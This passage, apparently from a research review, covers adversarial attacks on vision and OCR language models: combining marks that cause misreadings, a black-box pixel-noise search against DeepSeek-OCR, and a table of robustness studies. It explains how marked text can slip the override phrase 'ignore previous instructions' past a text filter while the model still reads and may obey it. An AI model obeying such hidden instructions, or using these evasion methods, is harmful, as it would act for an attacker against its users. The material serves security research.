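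Rendering text as an image removes instructions hidden in invisible characters, but combining marks can still make the model misread the document. If marks make it read "do not pay" as "do now pay", its summary will be wrong even though the document contained no injected command.

A model that is better at reading text with combining marks could help an attacker. A filter that searches the stored text for "ignore previous instructions" may miss the phrase when several letters carry marks. If the model reads the rendered text as a person would, it will recover the phrase and may obey it.

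### Attacks on newer models

Sun and colleagues' attack on DeepSeek-OCR is the closest of these studies to the search in *When Vision Fails*, because both use only the system's output text. Sun and colleagues' attack adds faint noise to the pixels of a page rather than marks to its letters. At each step, it tries adding and subtracting four random patterns of noise, compares the resulting transcripts with the original, and changes the image in the direction that makes the transcript differ more from the original. The search takes at most 181 calls.

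The results so far come from a small pilot. Sun and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the similarity between the new and original transcripts fell to 0.05 or below on a scale from 0 to 1. None of the nine English pages met this threshold. On a separate demonstration page, the transcript grew from 7,775 to 27,411 characters as the model repeated itself, and similarity fell to 0.057. Attempts to make the model produce specific text failed.

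This is weak evidence that the model would resist combining marks. Under the threshold, an attack succeeds only if it destroys almost the entire transcript, while a toxicity filter can fail because of one misread word. Faint noise can also disappear when the program rounds the pixel values and saves the image as a JPEG. Combining marks should survive both steps because they are solid black.

Recent models can fail on text that people read easily. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Visible Yet Unreadable*, split 100 eight-letter English words in half and printed the halves on top of each other, one in red and one in green. They report that people recognised all of them. The best model, GPT-5, scored 20%, even after being told that each image showed a fused eight-letter word. For Chinese idioms made from spliced characters, neither GPT-5 nor Claude Opus 4.1 got more than about 5% exactly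 right. Overlapping whole letters changes text much more than adding an accent does, but marks that cross a letter create a milder version of the same problem.

The table gives the date of each study and the main models it tested. Those models are months or years old, and several are small.

| Study | Date | Models | Change to the text or image | Changes chosen by a search? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
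| Yang and colleagues | 2025 | Their own small pixel model | Random lookalikes | No |
| Xing and colleagues | 2025 | Qwen2.5-VL 3B | Random accents, typing errors and word changes | No |
| Zhang and colleagues | 2025 | GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 1.5 Pro | Overlapping and spliced characters | No |
| Liang and colleagues | January 2026 | DeepSeek-OCR, Qwen2.5-VL 72B | Swapped, shuffled and random letters | No |
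| Karamolegkou and colleagues | 2026 | Qwen3-VL-8B, olmOCR-2-7B, DeepSeek-OCR | Reordered words and letters | No |
| Lee and colleagues | 2026 | GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen3.5-4B | Scrambled, random and lookalike letters | No |
| Cao and colleagues | 2026 | GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi-K3 | Collected images of hard-to-read text | No |
| Sun and colleagues | August 2026 | DeepSeek-OCR | Faint pixel noise | Yes |

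None of these experiments used a search to choose combining marks, so they can't show whether the 2023 attack would work on the models in the table. Testing this would be fairly simple, because the search uses only the model's output. At 352 calls per text, attacking 500 texts would take 176,000 calls per model. Adding a comparison with random marks, which the 2023 experiments lacked, would take only 500 more calls. If a developer had retrained a model on marked text, the search would have to run on the retrained version.
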